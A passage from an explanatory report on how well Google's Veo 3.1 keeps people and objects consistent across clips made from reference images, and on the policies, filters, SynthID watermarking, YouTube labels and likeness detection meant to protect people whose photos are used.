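A bad video can also get a high similarity score. Suppose the prompt asks the woman to turn to the boatman and speak. In one clip she stays frozen in the pose of her portrait, and every frame has a similarity of 1. In another she turns and speaks, and three sample frames score 0.90, 0.75 and 0.81, for an average of 0.82. The frozen clip scores higher even though it doesn't follow the prompt. For the same reason, if the January version of Veo produces more movement than the October one, it could score lower even if it preserves people's identity just as well.

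OpenS2V-Eval, a standard test for subject-to-video generation, contains 180 prompts in seven categories covering faces, bodies, objects and combinations of them. According to *Harnessing Intrinsic Subject-Aware Attention for Controllable Multi-Subject Video Generation*, its measures include FaceSim for faces, NexusScore for subjects in general, NaturalScore for naturalness and a measure of the amount of movement. A frozen clip would score well on the first two and badly on movement. The combined score may hide this weakness, so the separate scores are more useful.

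Zhou and colleagues, who built Tencent's Aura, had an AI model judge identity and copying separately. For each reference image, the model rates how well the video preserves the subject's identity and whether the subject looks like a "hard copy", a rigid duplicate that doesn't fit the video's light, pose or surroundings. A woman who keeps her face but moves naturally in the lagoon should do well on both. The model also has to allow for requests that deliberately change the subject, such as giving someone new clothes.

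A test can also make copying useless. *PROPS* (2026) checks whether image and video generators keep a prop's current look. If someone chips a mug halfway through a story, for example, copying an earlier picture of the intact mug would be wrong. A program that repeated the first frame scored 0.1 out of 100, and one that repeated the previous frame scored 0. SenseNova-U1.5, the strongest of four general-purpose models that work with both text and images, scored only 26.7.

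*Beyond Copy-Paste* (2026) tries to distinguish understanding a subject from copying it. Its most exact test needs access to the steps in which a model removes noise, which commercial services don't reveal, so the paper uses a rougher test for commercial models. Each of the 30 cases in that test has three reference images and a damaged video to repair. Kling O3 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 did better than the open-source system VACE. The paper did not test Veo, and outsiders could run only the rougher test on it because Google doesn't reveal the noise-removal steps either.

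### Votes on Veo's reference images

Human raters can notice errors such as a frozen pose or a swapped sleeve without a separate metric for each. In a preference test, they watch two clips made from the same prompt and reference images, usually without knowing which model made which, and choose the better one or declare a tie. But a rater may choose a clip for its lighting or movement even though the other has the better likeness.

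Google DeepMind published a test of Ingredients to Video, dated October 2025. Raters compared Veo with rivals on 364 examples, each with a prompt and one to three reference images. Each model made one 720p clip per example. The raters watched without sound, except when judging overall preference against models that could also generate sound when using reference images.

Google DeepMind reported that Veo led on overall preference and visual quality. It also claimed a lead on following the prompt for extending scenes and for first and last frames, but not for Ingredients to Video. The evaluation didn't measure likeness to the reference images separately. Likeness presumably affected raters' overall preference, but the result doesn't show how much.

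The test is a reasonable size. If each example produced one independent vote between Veo and a given rival, chance alone could shift a share near 50% by up to about five percentage points either way. A narrow lead could be luck, but a 20-point lead almost certainly wouldn't be. The test also used a single clip per example, which reflects what users get on their first attempt better than a selection of the best clips would.

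A bigger concern is that Veo's clips lasted eight seconds while all the others lasted ten, and raters saw them in full. The extra two seconds gave the rivals more time to finish the action, but also more time for a face to drift. Raters who noticed the pattern could work out which clip came from Veo. Google also chose the examples from its internal collection, so the test may favor Veo's strengths.

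Kuaishou published a very different result when it launched Kling Video O1 in late 2025. According to Kling AI, professionals compared pairs of clips without knowing which model had made them. The Decoder's *Kling's Video O1 launches as the first all-in-one video model* reproduces the company's result for video made from image references, in which Kling won 62% of the comparisons, tied 32% and lost 6%.

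Kuaishou summarised this as a "performance win ratio" of 247%, which is easy to misread. The company's *Kling-MotionControl Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula that produces the same figure, with G for wins, S for ties and B for losses:

(G + S) ÷ (B + S) = (62 + 32) ÷ (6 + 32) = 2.47

The ratio counts ties on both sides, which pulls it towards 100%. Excluding ties, Kling won about 91% of the comparisons, or roughly ten for every one it lost. The 247% figure therefore makes the gap look smaller than wins and losses alone do.

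However, the rival was weaker than some readers may have assumed. The Decoder named it as Google Veo 3.1, but the press release specifies Veo 3.1 Fast, the cheaper version. The Decoder's article doesn't give the number of comparisons, and it notes that nobody outside the company had verified the figures. The percentages also cover video from image references in general. For its later report on motion control, Kuaishou had raters judge separately how well identity was preserved, across 150 cases, and a similar breakdown for O1 would have been more useful here.

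| | Google's test | Kuaishou's test |
|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2025 | Late 2025 |
| Version of Veo | Veo 3.1 | Veo 3.1 Fast |
| Rivals | "Other leading video generation models" | Kling Video O1 |
| Sample | 364 examples | Not given in The Decoder's report |
| Result | Veo led on overall preference and visual quality | Kling won 62%, tied 32% and lost 6% |
| Relation to the January update | Before | Before |

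The two results can both be accurate, because Google published its test before Kling O1 came out and used a different version of Veo and different examples. Each company also reported that its own product won. Neither result supports a claim about the January update, but Kuaishou's suggests that Google was behind, at least with Fast. Google could settle much of the uncertainty by repeating its October test on the same 364 examples, asking about likeness and including old Veo clips among the rivals.

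Google DeepMind's page also reports larger tests in which raters preferred Veo 3.1, including one with 1,003 text prompts and one with 355 image-and-prompt pairs. The first used no images, and the second tested image-to-video, so neither measures how well Veo follows reference images.

### Benchmarks and leaderboards

No results for Veo 3.1's reference mode have been found in the academic benchmarks of 2025 and 2026. Papers that use OpenS2V-Eval often compare their systems with Kling 1.6. *Scaling Zero-Shot Reference-to-Video Generation* (2025) reported a total score 1.68% higher than Kling's. *RefAlign* (2026) reported a total of 60.42%, which its developers believed was the highest published at the time. They also found copy-paste faults in some of Kling 1.6's clips and said it sometimes made too little use of the background reference image. These comparisons don't show how either system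 would compare with Veo 3.1, which came out after Kling 1.6.

*Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance's April report on its model of that name, also leaves Veo out of its comparison. On video made from pictures of a subject, Seedance averaged 2.80 on a three-point scale for how well it carried out the task. Kling O1 scored 2.71, Vidu Q2 Pro 2.58 and Kling 3 Omni 2.50. The older Kling O1 outscored the newer Kling 3 Omni, so an update doesn't necessarily improve everything.

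*MultiRef-Compass* (2026), published in July, compares eight systems that accept several reference images, including Google's newer model, Gemini Omni, but not Veo 3.1. Each system received three views. In most of the tests with people, the researchers joined the views into one picture for any system that accepted only one image. Gemini 3.1 Pro, another Google model, did much of the judging. The researchers repeated its judgements to check that they were stable, but stable judgements can still be biased towards videos from Google's models.

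*OmniVBench* (September 2026) scores models on each task by averaging how faithful the video is to the references, how well it follows the instructions and how good it looks. These are the scores for Gemini Omni and its close competitor Kling 3.0 Omni.

| Task | Gemini Omni | Kling 3.0 Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 75.02 | 75.99 |
| Several pieces of content | 73.36 | 75.98 |
| Motion | 62.25 | 64.20 |
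| Structure | 70.13 | 71.12 |
| Style | 69.24 | 55.90 |
| Narrative | 75.11 | 68.59 |
| Mixed types of reference | 70.18 | 68.33 |
| Overall | 70.76 | 68.59 |

Gemini Omni was ahead overall because of large leads on style and narrative. Kling was slightly better on the two content tasks, by about one point with one piece of content and 2.6 points with several. These tasks seem closest to keeping a given character or object. The scores can't substitute for Veo's because Omni is a different model, and they don't separate likeness from the other two qualities.

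*AnimationBench* (2026), an April study of cartoon characters, tested Veo 3.1. The researchers used 10 well-known characters and designed 30 of their own, in case models had learned the famous ones in training. A test of Ingredients to Video would benefit from the same precaution, because a model might draw a famous character correctly while ignoring the reference image. However, each model made its 360 videos from prompts and source images, which appears to be ordinary image-to-video generation rather than Ingredients to Video. Veo's score would therefore mainly show how well it preserves a character already in the opening frame.

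Public leaderboards have the same limitation. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, ranks video models by asking the public to choose between clips without knowing which model made them. In early October 2025, before Veo 3.1 was released, Kling AI (2025) announced that its 2.5 Turbo model ranked first in both text-to-video and image-to-video, ahead of Google's Veo 3. A later ranking in either category would show whether people like Veo's clips in general, but voters who never see a reference image can't judge whether the character matches it.

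## What protects real people whose pictures are used as references?

Google relies on usage rules, automatic filters and a hidden watermark, and YouTube adds labels and a search for copied faces. These measures can block some abusive clips and help people recognise other clips as AI-generated. But a request to Veo contains only a prompt, pictures and settings, with no record of whether the person in a picture agreed to its use.

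The method that keeps an invented monster looking the same from scene to scene can also work for a real person, starting from a single photograph. A teacher could use the portrait on her school's website to make a history lesson trailer in which she walks through ancient Rome, but someone else could use it to generate a video of her shouting at a pupil.

Mistakes in her face might show colleagues who know her that the second clip is fake. Better identity consistency would remove that clue. It would also make it easier to produce several clips of the same supposed incident, which might convince people more than a single clip.

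### What Google's rules forbid

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, last changed in December 2024, bans impersonating a living or dead person "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive". It also bans harassment, intimate imagery made without consent, and using biometrics without legally required consent. The impersonation rule depends on deception, so a clearly labelled parody of a politician wouldn't break it even if the politician objected.

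Google's help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, has almost the same title but is stricter. It counts "using someone's image without their consent" as a privacy violation, so it's unclear whether a harmless, labelled clip of a colleague who never agreed would break the rules. Google may also make exceptions, for example for educational or artistic work.

Google looks for violations with automated systems and human reviewers. It notifies users when it confirms a violation and may restrict their accounts after repeated violations, though they can appeal the restrictions. The rules give Google grounds to act against someone who fakes a clip of the teacher, but they don't prevent a first attempt.

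### Checks before and after generation

Google's filters for prompts and uploaded photographs can stop an openly sexual or violent request. But a teacher's portrait is inoffensive, and the file is the same whether she or a stranger uploads it. Even a prompt in which a teacher shouts at a pupil could come from someone making a school drama.

In the Gemini API, Google also allows Veo 3.1 to generate only adults when a request includes reference images, though text prompts alone can produce people of any age in most regions. This protects children from having their photographs turned into video, but it blocks some harmless uses, such as a parent putting a child in a birthday film. Judging age from a picture is error-prone for people close to 18, and the setting doesn't check whether adults agreed to the use of their pictures.

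In the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa, Google allows only the adult setting for all Veo 3.1 requests. That limit already applies to reference images everywhere, so the regional rule affects clips made from text alone and adds no protection for people in reference images.

Google then runs each finished video through more safety filters, which could catch a clip that turned out worse than its prompt suggested. It also checks for memorization, which usually means a model reproduces its training material too closely. The memorization check probably does little to protect the teacher, because her face came from the user's upload and not from Veo's training data.

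### What the watermark can establish

Google embeds an imperceptible watermark, SynthID, in the videos its tools generate. Google DeepMind (2024) extended SynthID to Veo in May 2024 and said that it covered every frame of a video, so a two-second excerpt from a Veo clip should still contain 48 marked frames. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining SynthID* that European Union rules requiring AI-generated media to be marked took effect on 2 August 2026, and that Google has signed the accompanying code of practice.

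The Gemini app has been able to check images for the watermark since November 2025. It has been able to check videos since 18 December 2025, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, which cites Google's announcement. A user uploads a video of up to 90 seconds and 100 MB and asks whether Google AI made it. Gemini checks the picture and the sound separately and reports which parts contain a watermark, which can help users find a Veo shot inserted into real footage. Users can check about ten videos, or five minutes in total, in any 24 hours.

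In October 2026 Google also opened a separate website, SynthID Detector, to anyone who signs in. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the site recognises watermarks from Google, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. A positive result therefore no longer necessarily means that the watermark is Google's.

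| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The Gemini app finds a watermark | Google's AI made or edited at least part of the video | Whether the people shown agreed, and how much of the scene is real |
| SynthID Detector finds a watermark | An AI tool that uses SynthID probably made or edited the file | Whether the people shown agreed, and whether the tool was Google's |
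| Neither finds a watermark | The file contains no clear SynthID signal | Whether the video is real, came from another AI tool or lost its watermark |

The Gemini app would detect AI use in both the teacher's own trailer and the fake clip of her shouting. This would help her show that the clip involved AI, but she would need other evidence that she hadn't made or approved it.

Google gives inconsistent advice about what a missing watermark means. *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says it means Google AI didn't create or edit the file, but later says that detection may fail after many alterations. The second statement is safer to rely on, and it matches the advice on the SynthID Detector website.

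### How well detection has worked

The best published accuracy figures are for images. Rijo reports that Google DeepMind researchers tested a version of SynthID meant for other companies, and it detected 99.72% of marked images even after the hardest alterations they tried. The next best method detected 83.37%. The researchers set the false positive rate at 1 in 1,000 unmarked images.

Those results come from SynthID's own developer and may not carry over to Veo clips. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, explains that a video watermark also has to survive edits to the video's timeline, such as clipping, and the processing that websites apply to uploads.

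SynthID has exposed at least one widely shared fake of a real person. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes a hoax image of US senator Mitch McConnell that kept its watermark through screenshots and reposts on several platforms. Many people had seen the image before it was exposed, so the watermark helped correct the record but didn't stop the hoax from spreading.

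A case from January 2026 went less well. The White House had posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest, and reporters asked Gemini to check it for SynthID. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) recounts three different answers about the same picture:

- Google's AI had probably made or altered it.
- It was an authentic photograph. This answer did not mention SynthID.
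- SynthID showed that it was not made with Google AI.

Google spokesperson Katelin Jabbari told the reporters that nobody at the company could reproduce the first answer and that Google was trying to understand the discrepancy. Google later had nothing to add. The Intercept couldn't establish whether the first answer was a false alarm or the third had missed a real watermark. Older kinds of evidence settled the main question. A government minister had already posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed, and her lawyer, who was there, said she hadn't cried.

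Six months later, the fact-checking site Lead Stories tested real and AI-generated files in pairs and found that Gemini mixed up results within a chat, a fault that also affected videos (Schenk, 2026, *Warning*). Gemini cleared some AI-generated files and flagged some real ones. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had released a fix worldwide, and the site's own tests appeared to confirm this.

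In both cases a chatbot relayed the result, so the errors don't necessarily mean the watermark detector itself failed. SynthID Detector avoids this problem by reporting the result directly.

Gemini also adds its own reasoning to the watermark check, which can mislead users when there is no watermark to find. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, showed ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok unwatermarked videos from OpenAI's Sora model. The chatbots failed to identify them as AI-generated in 78% to 95% of cases, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Fail to Detect AI-Generated Videos, Enabling Misinformation Spread* (2026). Only 10% of Gemini's responses disclosed that it couldn't detect AI-generated content. The tests didn't cover Veo or SynthID, but they are a good reason to ignore a chatbot's opinion that an unmarked video looks real.

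### Labels on YouTube

The January update brought Ingredients to Video to YouTube Shorts, so users can turn a photograph into a clip and publish it without leaving Google's products. YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI content, including video that makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't. The clip of the teacher shouting would need disclosure, but not a clearly unrealistic clip, such as one of her riding a unicorn through a fantasy world.

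YouTube made these labels more prominent in May 2026, four months after the feature reached Shorts. According to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, the label on a realistic Short now appears over the video, and YouTube adds one automatically if its systems detect significant use of realistic AI. Creators can't remove the label from clips they make with Veo inside YouTube. They can usually remove an automatic label from clips made elsewhere, unless the file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated.

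Viewers may not notice or understand a visible mark. Annie Lab's *False* (2025), a fact-check, documented an eight-second clip of a television reporter in Mexico City that went viral in June 2025. Some people took it for real news, although it had a Veo logo in the corner as well as SynthID. The clip probably wasn't made from reference images, because the reporter speaks in it and Ingredients to Video had no sound at that time. YouTube's written label may be clearer than a small logo, but viewers still have to read it.

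A label doesn't make up for missing consent either. *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Google's warning that labelling a video does "not allow you to use someone's likeness without permission". Labelling alone doesn't reduce how often YouTube recommends a video or affect whether it can earn money. Creators who repeatedly fail to disclose AI content may have their videos removed or lose access to YouTube's revenue-sharing programme.

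### Searching for a copied face

YouTube's likeness detection looks for a particular person's face, no matter which AI tool made the video. To use it, the teacher would need to be over 18 and own or manage a channel. She would submit a government ID and a short video of her face, from which YouTube makes a mathematical template. YouTube then scans each new upload once and shows her any videos that may contain an altered or AI-generated version of her face.

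She has to enrol before the fake appears, because YouTube doesn't scan older videos. YouTube warns that the tool may also find genuine footage of her. YouTube also says it won't remove every video someone complains about, because it considers factors such as parody and satire.

YouTube opened the tool to members of its revenue-sharing programme in October 2025 and to all adult creators in May 2026, though not in every country. Since August, people who find a match have also been able to make a claim that blocks the video completely. The uploader can dispute the claim by stating that the person explicitly consented. This is a rare case where someone may be held responsible for a lack of consent, though only after the video is published.

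YouTube has called the number of removals through the tool "very small", according to eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities*. That could mean harmful fakes were rare, the tool missed them or few people asked for removal. YouTube made the comment before it opened the tool to all adult creators and introduced blocking claims, so the number may have risen since.

YouTube has also begun to use voices to detect impersonation. In September, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) reported that voice matching would make likeness detection more accurate. In December, YouTube introduced detection of imitated singing voices, according to *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (Flynn, 2026). Veo 3.1 can't copy a voice from a recording, so these additions matter less for clips straight from it, and the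 teacher's face would probably still be the best way to find the fake.

### Complaints about clips on other sites

If the clip appears on another website, the teacher can report its maker to Google. Google accepts complaints from adults with personal accounts in regions where it can verify their identity with a selfie. She would upload the clip, and the form would reject it if Google's automated system classified the clip as not made by Google AI. The process is meant for images and videos made in the Gemini app, so it may not cover a clip from Flow or the Gemini API.

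Google may block or restrict the maker's account if it upholds the complaint, but it doesn't tell the person who complained how the investigation is going. The form can't be used to get the clip taken down, so the teacher would have to contact the website that hosts it, or use Google's separate reporting tools if she believes the clip is illegal.
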